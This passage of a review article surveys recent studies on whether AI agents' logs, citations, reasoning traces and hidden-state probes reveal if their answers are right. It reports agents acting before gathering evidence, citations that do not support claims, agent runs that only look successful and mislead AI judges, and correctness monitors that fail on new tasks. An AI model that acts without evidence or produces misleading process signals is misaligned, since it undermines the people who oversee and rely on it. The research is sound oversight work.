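
| Model | Judges a proposed action correctly | Completes a single-action case | Acts before the evidence is complete | Succeeds when it acts after the evidence is complete |
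|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 60.3% | 38.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 52.7% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 61.1% | 38.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 58.8% | 37.3% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 32.1% | 66.9% | 97.7% |

In the judging task, the model only had to say whether to allow, block or defer an action someone else had proposed. In the single-action cases, it had to find the evidence itself and then carry out exactly one correct action. Many failures came before the action, when the model had not finished investigating. Once it had the required evidence, it almost always acted correctly.

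The program counts an early refund as a failure even if the refund was right, so the completion rates don't measure the share of correct refunds. The benchmark therefore can't show how often acting without evidence leads to a wrong result, and without that number, nobody can calculate the Behavioral Lift of having the evidence. It does measure success with complete evidence, which is the other half of the comparison. Nine of the ten combinations of model and harness succeeded 93% to 100% of the time, and the tenth succeeded 83% of the time.

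The gap between judging and doing also depends on how much the agent has to do. On the same 100 cases, three combinations judged 95% to 99% of the actions correctly but completed only 28% to 52% of the cases. Lin and colleagues ran a control in which the agents received a proposed action in both versions and only had to decide whether to allow it. The gap shrank to 5–13 percentage points in four of the six combinations with complete data. Badly formatted answers distorted the other two comparisons.

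An agent can call the right tool and still not get the evidence it needs. In 43 cases, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable. The three combinations they tested still acted in 66 runs, about half the total. In 65 of those 66, the agent called the tool that should have supplied the record, although it may not always have seen that the record was missing before it acted. Someone who skimmed the list of calls would conclude that the agent had consulted the right source, and would learn that the record was missing only by reading the results.

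More searching didn't make the agents more careful either. When Lin and colleagues added irrelevant records to these cases, the agents made about one extra lookup per run, but how often they acted didn't clearly change.

### Do successful agents use more tools?

The number of calls is the easiest thing to see in a log. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps, taken from 1,000 runs by five models, as correct, neutral or wrong. The runs came from four existing benchmarks. HotpotQA and GAIA require agents to find information, while BFCL and τ²-Bench involve longer sequences of tool calls or conversations with a user.

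| Benchmark | Steps in successful runs | Steps in failed runs | Wrong steps in successful runs | Wrong steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.7 | 5.2 | 14.0% | 64.6% |
| GAIA | 4.0 | 7.8 | 12.4% | 62.6% |
| τ²-Bench | 12.6 | 15.8 | 8.0% | 48.0% |
| BFCL | 11.5 | 9.6 | 3.8% | 31.9% |

Failed runs were longer on average than successful ones on three of the four benchmarks. Fan and colleagues attribute the exception to a rule in BFCL that ends a round as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool, which cuts some failing runs short. Harder tasks need more steps and also fail more often, so these averages can't show whether longer runs are more likely to fail among tasks of equal difficulty.

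The share of wrong steps separates successful from failed runs much more clearly, but the labelling method widened the gap. The labellers could see the official solutions, and they had to mark every step that depended on an earlier mistake as wrong until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated. A low share of wrong steps can also be misleading. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on hard tasks, before it could make more mistakes.

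The type of tool may matter more than the number of calls. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How to "train" a surgeon?*, tested agents on surgical images, mostly with questions that a panel of models had answered badly without tools. The agents could call a perception tool, which outlines and numbers regions of the image, and a tool for searching surgical textbooks, guidelines, videos and case records. On questions about which instruments are visible and what they are doing, four agents called the perception tool in 81.9% of failed runs and 66.2% of successful ones.

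Only 71 of these 1,200 runs succeeded. The figures imply that agents answered correctly 4.8% of the time when they called the perception tool and 10.5% of the time when they didn't.

Difficulty explains a little of this. The agents called the perception tool in 78.2% of runs on questions that asked only for the names of the instruments, and in 95.0% of runs on much harder questions that also asked what each instrument was doing and to which tissue. But even if every run on the harder questions had failed, the agents would have called the tool in about 79% of failed runs on the easier ones, against 66% of successful ones. The rest of the gap could come from differences between the four models or between types of surgery. Zhang and colleagues did adjust for the type of task when they analyzed the use of both tools across the whole benchmark. Runs that used both had succeeded less often, but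 the adjustment removed most of that relationship, and use of the search tool was then associated with success.

A tool that agents call more often in failed runs may still be helping them. When Zhang and colleagues switched both tools on, with the instructions otherwise matched, all five models they tested got better at naming instruments, by 1.4 to 9.7 points on a score that penalises both missed instruments and false reports. The perception tool's contribution is less certain, because switching off only that tool improved the score for two models and lowered it for two others.

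The total number of calls barely predicted success in this study. Across all the tasks, successful runs averaged 2.32 calls and failed runs averaged 2.36. Some calls also gave the agent nothing it could use. When GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to identify surgical actions, the perception tool found no usable regions in at least 90% of their runs.

### Carrying on after an error

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks that remained solvable despite faulty tools. The faults included out-of-date instructions, timeouts, changed formats and conflicting sources. Across the models, the correlation between the number of calls and accuracy was 0.33, which could easily be chance with only twelve models. The most accurate model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks with 0.77 calls for each tool the task specified. GPT-4o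 made 0.95 calls per tool and solved 35.9%.

Tian and colleagues classify 48.6% of failed runs as "ineffective continuation", in which the agent keeps making many calls after an error but doesn't recover. They applied the category only to failed runs, so the figure doesn't show how often agents that continue after an error fail. An agent can also continue successfully, for example by retrying after a timeout and getting the data.

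After a first error, every model most often retried the same tool, but models that did so more often were not clearly more or less accurate. Tian and colleagues let five models try again after a failure on a sample of 200 tasks. A short description of what was wrong with the tools raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while ten extra rounds without it raised accuracy by only 3.5 to 11.5. A retry is therefore more promising if the agent has changed something that addresses the error, which a reader can often see by comparing the two calls.

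### Straying from the usual path

Comparing runs by the same model on the same task removes the effect of task difficulty. This is possible because agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of a set of computer tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times.

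Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed three runs by each of 22 models on 108 tasks involving everyday and professional software. In 515 pairings of a model with a task, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by the same family of models as the one under study. Lee then measured how closely each run matched the list:

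overlap = number of tools in both the run and the list / number of tools in either

If the usual list has five tools, a run that uses exactly those five scores 1. A run that uses four of them and one other tool scores 4/6, or 0.67.

Successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed runs on average. Lee estimates that a difference of this size is associated with about a five-percentage-point higher chance of success. The pattern held after Lee controlled for the length of the run, and when the list contained only general-purpose tools. This is good evidence that the choice of tools helps predict success even after accounting for the difficulty of the task, but it is a weak predictor for any single run. Successful runs were closer to the usual path than failed ones in only 59.8% of the pairings.

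Successful and failed runs were about equally close to the usual path for the first half of their length, and differed clearly only towards the end. Lee sees this as gradual drift that causes failure, and reports that one unusual call raised the probability that the next would be unusual by 22.7 percentage points. The unusual calls could also be a symptom of trouble, since an agent that can't get the usual tools to work may try others. Lee acknowledges that the study can't rule out a hidden factor that affects both the path and the outcome.

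Even if straying from the usual path is only a symptom of failure, it can still serve as a warning. Lee calculates that restarting the one-third of runs furthest from the usual path, once they are three-quarters complete, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but has not tested this. The method also needs several successful runs of the same task, so it suits repeated work better than one-off requests. If a task has more than one good solution, an agent can leave the usual path and still be right.

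### Citations that don't support the claim

Research agents search the web and write reports with links to their sources. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined the citations of 14 models on 130 research questions, checking whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94% to 100% of the links worked and 81% to 96% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who clicks on a link and skims the page would therefore accept many citations that don't support the claims.

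When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and on-topic pages both stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources.

The scoring may exaggerate the fall. A language model judged whether each page supported the claim. The method also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the agent may not have meant to attribute to that source. If more searching produced longer passages, this would lower the score. An unsupported claim can also be true, so these percentages measure citation quality, not the accuracy of the reports.

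Other work suggests that the problem is common. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes sources that don't exist from real sources that don't support the claim. It cites a test on 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Even a source that supports the claim may be unreliable. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the claim, the citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability together.

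### Image crops that change nothing

Some vision-language models can zoom in by requesting an enlarged crop of an image. The crop seems to show what the answer rests on, but *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) points out that it is useful in this way only if the model actually uses it. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested this by replacing every crop a model requested with one of the same shape from a random part of the image. These are the results on V*, a benchmark of questions about fine visual detail:

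| Model | Right without zooming | Right with the requested crops | Right with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

The random crops made almost no difference to DeepEyes and Thyme, so we can learn little about how they reached their answers from a log of their zooming. Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models did much worse with random crops. Part of their drop came from running out of calls, because they often detected that a crop was wrong and called the tool again. Mini-o3 reached its limit in 84.8% of runs. But accuracy stayed well below normal even when Wang and colleagues made the models answer at the limit, which suggests that these models use the crops' content.

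Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of single crops. They took the probability the model gave to the right option and subtracted that of the strongest wrong option, which gives the right option's lead. The effect of a crop is

effect = lead after the requested crop − lead after a random crop

For DeepEyes, 81% of crops changed the lead, which runs from −1 to 1, by less than 0.01. The figure was 56% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but that model often had the right answer before it zoomed, so the crop could add little.

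Qwen3-VL-8B's crops had an average effect of +0.28 in runs that ended in a right answer and −0.20 in runs that ended in a wrong one. Readers can't use this difference to spot wrong answers, because calculating the effect requires knowing the right option. Part of the difference is also to be expected, since a crop that pushes the model towards a wrong option makes a wrong answer more likely.

A reader can at least check whether a crop contains the object the question is about. *CodeV* (2025) used this check and found that faithful use of the zoom tool became less common as images got larger and tasks got harder. A crop of the wrong place is a reason to doubt the answer if the model relies on its crops, but it means little for a model like DeepEyes, which did just as well with random crops.

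### Checking what the tools returned

Several of these misleading logs look convincing only to someone who reads the calls without the results. Judging each step in context is more informative. Fan and colleagues showed this by having five models choose the best of eight attempts at each GAIA question. DeepSeek-V3.2, in its reasoning mode, chose a right answer 56.6% of the time when it judged only whether an attempt had succeeded, and 64.2% when it also used its own scores for the steps. The step scores helped all five models, by 2 to 15 percentage points. Question difficulty can't explain these gains, because the models were choosing among attempts at the same question.

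Kim and colleagues make such checks easier by collecting every call and its result in an "evidence bank". A language model then judges whether each of the agent's written thoughts follows from the results so far. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly judged whether a thought was made up 95.2% of the time with the evidence bank, compared with 89.7% with the ordinary log. The researchers had inserted the made-up thoughts themselves, so those an agent produces on its own may be harder to catch. The method also flags anything the agent recalls from training that no tool has returned, even if it is true.

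The most informative features of a log are therefore specific to the task: whether a required fact appears in the results, whether it concerns the right charge or customer, and whether it arrived before the agent acted. Checking them requires knowing which facts the task needs. A company's refund policy can list those facts in advance, and a program can then check every log. Nobody can write such a list for an open-ended research question, so a reader who wants to rely on a claim has to find the passage in the source that supports it.

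## Do people judge answers better when they can read the reasoning?

A person who can't check an answer may still be able to follow the reasoning behind it. Reading the reasoning helps them judge the answer only if it makes right answers more convincing than wrong ones. If it makes both more convincing by the same amount, the reader trusts the system more but doesn't judge its answers any better. Experiments can separate these effects by showing some people only the answer and others the answer with its reasoning.

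### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

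Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers. The other groups each also saw the full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

The paper gives the share of right answers that each group accepted, and the share of its accepted answers that were right (P). Because half of all the answers were right, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers accepted:

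accepted wrong = accepted right × (1 − P) / P

For full traces, this is 76.0% × 42.1 / 57.9, or 55.3%.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

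In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people full reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only two. A second table in the paper, with slightly different figures, shows no rise for wrong answers. These results don't fit well with the paper's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The paper also states that traces increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but that share was lower for people who saw the trace (41.9%) than for those who saw only the answer (47.3%).

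The traces apparently helped people recognise right answers but not reject wrong ones, and people who read the traces still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People who said they couldn't solve a problem also benefited, making correct judgements 59% of the time with the trace and 47% with only the answer.

The sample is too small for a firm conclusion. Each group judged about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points, and somewhat more because each person made several judgements. The 15-point rise barely exceeds that margin, and none of the differences for wrong answers do. But a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues cite, also supports the conclusion that explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. In that study, explanations made people rely more on both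 correct and incorrect answers to general-knowledge questions.

People also put too much weight on whether a trace felt helpful. In 56.5% of cases, they said the trace helped them understand how the model reached its answer, and they accepted 87% of those answers. They accepted only 36% of the rest. The paper's figures imply that 55% of the answers with a "helpful" trace were right, compared with 44% of the others. Feeling helped therefore had some predictive value, but far too little to justify a 51-point gap in acceptance.

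### The same accuracy by a different route

People judged 60% of answers correctly when they saw either full reasoning traces or two-sided arguments, about 6.6 points more than when they saw the answer alone. Traces increased the share of right answers that people accepted by 15 points, but reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected by two points. Two-sided arguments increased both shares by about seven points.

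Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, describes this difference with two numbers. One, called d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. The other, the criterion c, measures how much it takes for the judge to accept an answer:

d′ = z(accepted right) − z(accepted wrong)

c = −½ [z(accepted right) + z(accepted wrong)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means the judge accepts answers more readily.

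People who saw only the answer had a d′ (ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) of 0.19 and a c (bias, with lower values meaning more willingness to accept answers) of −0.18. Two-sided arguments raised d′ to 0.54 and left c almost unchanged, at −0.19. Full traces raised d′ by about as much, to 0.57, but also lowered c to −0.42. Because readers of traces were more willing to accept answers in general, they were no better at rejecting wrong ones.

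Whether traces or two-sided arguments work better depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, 73% of judgements would be correct with traces and 66% with two-sided arguments. But accepting every answer would do better than either, at 90%. Two-sided arguments work better when the AI is often wrong or when accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful.

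The arguments against an answer don't have to identify a real flaw. In one example, the model had correctly evaluated an integral by using a function's symmetry. The argument against it was that someone might misapply the symmetry or get a sign wrong, although the model had done neither. Such warnings may help mainly by reminding people that a fluent argument can be wrong. They could also make people doubt good answers, although the people who saw them accepted more right answers than those who saw no explanation.

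### The format people like

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of setting out reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in each format and kept the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then inserted one wrong calculation or false premise into some of the traces. Fifty participants looked for the errors and later chose their favourite format.

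| Format | Chose it as favourite | Found the inserted error | Saw an error in a correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |

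Plans were the most popular format, but people found far fewer errors in them than in plain steps. The difference in popularity was small, at 13 people against 11. People who preferred a series of smaller problems had some reason to, since that format was nearly as good as plain steps for finding errors. It led to more false alarms, but the difference amounts to about three people, because each participant judged only one problem per format in this part of the study.

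The formats also differed in content as well as layout, because GPT-5 wrote a new solution for each one and the factual problems contained inserted errors in only two of the six formats. Participants saw all six solutions to the same problem, so they could use one to spot a mistake in another.

Natural mistakes may be harder to find than inserted ones. Lim and colleagues gave each error a definite location, but a model that misreads a problem at the start may reason consistently from there. GPT-5 did this in its mistaken kidney diagnosis, and a reader could have found the error only by looking at the scan.

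Better evidence supports changing how the same reasoning is displayed. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students solutions to school mathematics problems, either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive displays. All three displays highlighted the quantities in matching colours and kept the problem visible beside the solution. One showed the steps as text, one as lines of code and one as a diagram of connected calculations. Students correctly judged 73.5% of the solutions in ordinary text and 80.6% to 85.6% in the interactive displays. They also located the wrong step more often with the interactive displays, doing so 85.2% of the time with the diagram, compared with 66.1% with ordinary text.

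However, nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. The experiment therefore shows that a better display can help people find errors, but it provides little evidence about whether they would also reject correct solutions more often. Zhou and colleagues also used inserted errors.

Readers may also prefer a format that doesn't improve their judgement. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model write its solutions as self-contained steps, each with its goal, assumptions and result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on. In an experiment with 80 people and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, readers rated this format easier to use and more useful than an ordinary reasoning trace. But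 they judged 62% of answers correctly, against 68% for readers of ordinary traces, a difference that could be due to chance. The new traces were about three times as long, which may have offset the benefit of their structure.

Ease of reading is generally a poor substitute for measured accuracy. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people considered summaries and after-the-fact explanations easier to understand than DeepSeek-R1's raw traces. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people made slightly fewer correct judgements with summaries than with full traces.

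### Confident wording and missing steps

Readers notice some flaws in reasoning much more often than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture, a description of a situation, and a model's reasoning about whether it was morally acceptable. In some versions, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69% of people noticed a contradiction and 66% an invented detail, but only 39% noticed a missing step. About 16% reported an error in sound reasoning.

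Some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to need stating. But omissions are also harder to notice than contradictions. A reader can find a contradiction in the text itself, but to notice an omission they first have to work out what the argument needs.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone by adding words such as "might" or "definitely". People reported errors in 50.4% of hedged traces, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These averages seem to include traces without errors, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. The effect was strongest for missing steps, though, where readers had the least evidence of an error. Confident wording apparently made people less likely to object to the reasoning, but it did not make them agree with the verdict more or say they trusted the model more.

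People who spotted an error rated their trust at 2.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.1 for those who missed one and 3.2 for those who read sound reasoning. People who disliked the verdict may have looked harder for errors, so spotting one may not be what lowered their trust. Moral questions rarely have an answer that everyone accepts, so the experiment measures how well people find flaws in reasoning, not how well they identify right answers.

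### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the answers of other models, and these judges often see the reasoning too. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge a small model's answers to 500 factual questions, first without its reasoning and then with it. Only 23.2% of the answers were right. These are the results for four of the judges, with d′ calculated from the published figures:

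| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without and with reasoning | Right answers accepted, without and with reasoning | d′, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50%, 86% | 84%, 96% | 1.02, 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 30%, 29% | 89%, 83% | 1.73, 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45%, 23% | 91%, 75% | 1.49, 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29%, 8% | 91%, 56% | 1.88, 1.59 |

Seeing the reasoning made none of the four judges better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by d′, although some of the declines in d′ are small enough to be noise. Qwen3-8B, the smallest judge, accepted most wrong answers once it saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues argue that stronger models are more selective and can use the reasoning as evidence. Claude's share of correct judgements did rise, from 75.8% to 84.0%, but it also rejected many more right answers, and a stricter judge scores well when three-quarters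 of the answers are wrong. The judges had to give a verdict immediately, so models that reason before judging might do better.

The appearance of the reasoning clearly influenced the models' judgments. When Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, to the start of a reasoning trace and left the answer unchanged, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. Adding statements at the end had less effect.

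*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers about images. When the answers came with step-by-step reasoning, the judges accepted 71% of wrong answers on average, up from 58%, and 88% of right answers, up from 77%. They became more willing to accept answers overall (the criterion fell by 0.45), but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) showed no clear change. Palod and colleagues describe the same pattern in people, but it is much clearer here than in their data.

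The judges were responding to the content of the explanations. They accepted slightly fewer answers when the explanation was generic text that gave no reasons, and far fewer when the reasoning was copied from a different question. But when an explanation supported the answer, judges often believed the explanation over what the image showed. They reversed their judgment on more than a third of the answers they had first called "definitely incorrect".

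Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning, though explanations swayed Luna on a second set of questions. Cai and colleagues also tried telling judges either to be conservative or to answer the question themselves first. On average, judges rejected more wrong answers with either instruction, but the effect varied by model. The conservative instruction helped one judge by 22.7 percentage points and made another slightly worse.

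AI judges, like people, have trouble noticing missing steps. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports that they consistently overrate the completeness of reasoning when steps have been deleted. In Park and colleagues' tests, the share of omissions judges caught depended heavily on their instructions. Judges caught 31% when asked generally to look for errors and 79% when given a list of error types, with false alarms on 20% of sound traces in both cases. When told to look specifically for omissions, they caught 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. The list made judges better at distinguishing flawed traces from sound ones, whereas the narrower instruction mostly made them more likely to flag any trace.

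Models that judge agents have a similar weakness. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether models could tell an agent's real successes from runs that only appeared successful. On a customer-service benchmark, the best AUROC was 0.64. The judges tended to treat a long, complex series of calls as a sign that the agent had finished the task, even when it had made none of the required changes. Giving the best judge the full task specification didn't help; its AUROC was 0.63.

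## What predicts correctness better than the look of the process?

Developers can estimate whether an answer is right without relying on how the trace looks. They can read the model's hidden states, ask the same question several times, track the model's uncertainty as it writes, grade each step, or have a program check a formal proof. These methods differ greatly in their requirements and cost.

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost per answer |
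|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | Access to the model's internals, and many answers already marked right or wrong | Almost none |
| Self-consistency | Answers that a program can compare | Several more complete answers |
| Uncertainty along the trace | The model's word probabilities, and marked answers | Small for the simplest measures |
| Step grader | A second model that can judge steps | At least one reading of the trace |
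| Formal proof checking | A claim that someone can state in a formal language | Writing the proof as code, often a large job |

### Reading the hidden states

To build a probe for correctness, researchers have a model answer many questions with known answers. For each answer they save one hidden state, h, from a chosen layer, and mark the answer right or wrong. They then fit a weight for every number in h, so that a weighted sum predicts the mark:

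P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers test the probe on questions they held back. In LLaVA-1.5, h contains 4,096 numbers that the model already calculates, so using a trained probe takes one multiplication per number.

Mann and colleagues, who found that the sharpness of attention predicted nothing, tested probes on the same object-presence questions. These are the AUROCs:

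| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The probe was the best signal for two of the three models but not for PaliGemma. On other tasks, it also did less well than the probability PaliGemma gave its answer, with AUROCs of 0.80 against 0.89 on general questions about images and 0.81 against 0.86 on questions about text in images. A developer would need to test a probe on each model and task before relying on it.

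A probe of a model's hidden states can predict correctness before there is any process to look at. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state at the last word of a programming problem, before the model had written any code. The probe predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for predictions based on the problem's length. Since there was no code yet to contain a bug, the probe must have picked up what kinds of problem the model tends to fail. It can therefore help decide which answers to check, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same problem, because both start from the same hidden state.

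### Do probes carry over to new tasks?

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models write up to ten programs per problem and then judge each program with a single "Yes" or "No". They trained some probes to predict whether the program worked and others to predict whether the model's verdict was right. The training problems came from LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, whereas BigCodeBench consists of practical tasks that use software libraries.

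| What the probe predicts | Model | Tested on LiveCodeBench | Tested on BigCodeBench | Trained and tested on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the program works | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Whether the program works | gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Whether the verdict is right | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Whether the verdict is right | gpt-oss-20b | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

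The probes for working programs were much less accurate on BigCodeBench. This was mostly because it is harder to predict whether a program works there, since even probes trained on BigCodeBench did only slightly better. The probes for verdicts fell to chance, so a developer who saw only the 0.83 might have trusted a monitor that didn't work on a different kind of programming task.

Changing the programming language lowered the verdict probes' scores less. They fell from about 0.77 to 0.67 when Campos and colleagues trained the probes on programs in one language and tested them on programs in another. For Qwen3-Coder, the researchers reduced this loss by limiting the probe to six directions in the hidden state that controlled the verdict. They found these directions by copying parts of the hidden state from one program's run into another's and checking whether the verdict changed. The method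 did not reliably help for gpt-oss.

Much of the methods' remaining success came from picking up differences in problem difficulty. When the language changed, they predicted whether programs worked with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 across all problems, but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem.

Other studies of transfer range from good to very bad:

- In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on school mathematics worked nearly as well on olympiad problems as one trained on them, and the reverse was almost as successful. Both tasks are mathematics.
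- *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations, which are made-up or unsupported statements. On a new dataset they scored 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries, although their training data had included summaries.
- *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes for truthfulness, which scored above 0.95 on the type of statement they had learned from. One that had learned from a particular kind of lie scored about 0.28 on other types, so it usually ranked them backwards. A probe trained on every type did well on all of them.

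A probe fitted to one model can check text written by another, but it may fail when applied to the other model's hidden states. *CHORD* (2026) tested the second use and found that detectors fell close to chance, since the same position in the vector can mean something else in a different model. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), the probe stayed with its own model, which processed text from other models, and performance typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. A company could therefore use a probe on a small open model to check text from a closed one.

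Hidden states don't always predict correctness better than the visible text does. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined answers whose first 48 tokens did not yet state a conclusion. A probe of the hidden states predicted whether the answers would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76, but a language model trained to make the same prediction from the visible text did better across questions. The probe's advantage over a person skimming a trace may come partly from training on hundreds of marked examples.

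### Asking ten times

Self-consistency needs no marked examples and no access to the model's internals. Suppose a model answers the salt-marsh problem described earlier ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. It gives 14 seven times, 16 twice and 3 once. The developer takes the most common answer, 14, and uses the share of samples that gave it as a confidence score:

agreement = 7 / 10 = 0.7

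The idea is that a model that knows the answer will reach it repeatedly, while a model that is guessing will give different answers.

For the vision-language models, agreement among ten samples had a correlation of 0.43 with correctness, the strongest that Mann and colleagues found for any signal based only on a model's outputs. When all ten samples agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time. Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating a single answer. If a model answers a yes-or-no question in one word, agreement is just a rough estimate of that word's probability, so it shouldn't predict correctness much better than the probability itself. Yet the AUROC was about 0.79 for agreement and 0.54 for probability. The sampled answers may have been longer than one word, or the two measurements may have differed in some other way.

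Althoubi also found that agreement was a good signal. In two sizes of Qwen3, agreement among eight samples per question had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on competition mathematics and 0.81 to 0.89 across four other benchmarks. Althoubi also fitted a combination of agreement and five other signals, including length, hedging and a probe, on the competition mathematics. On the other benchmarks, the combination did no better than agreement alone.

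Multiple-choice questions limit how well agreement can do, because some right answers are lucky guesses. One Gemma model got 38.6% right on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew 18.1% and guessed another 20.5% correctly. Lucky guesses therefore make up 53% of its right answers, and nothing in the model's output can distinguish them from unlucky ones. Even a perfect signal would rank the 47% it knew above every wrong answer and do no better than chance on the rest:

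0.47 + ½ × 0.53 = 0.735

The model's actual AUROC for agreement was 0.605, which is less disappointing against a maximum of 0.735 than against 1.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

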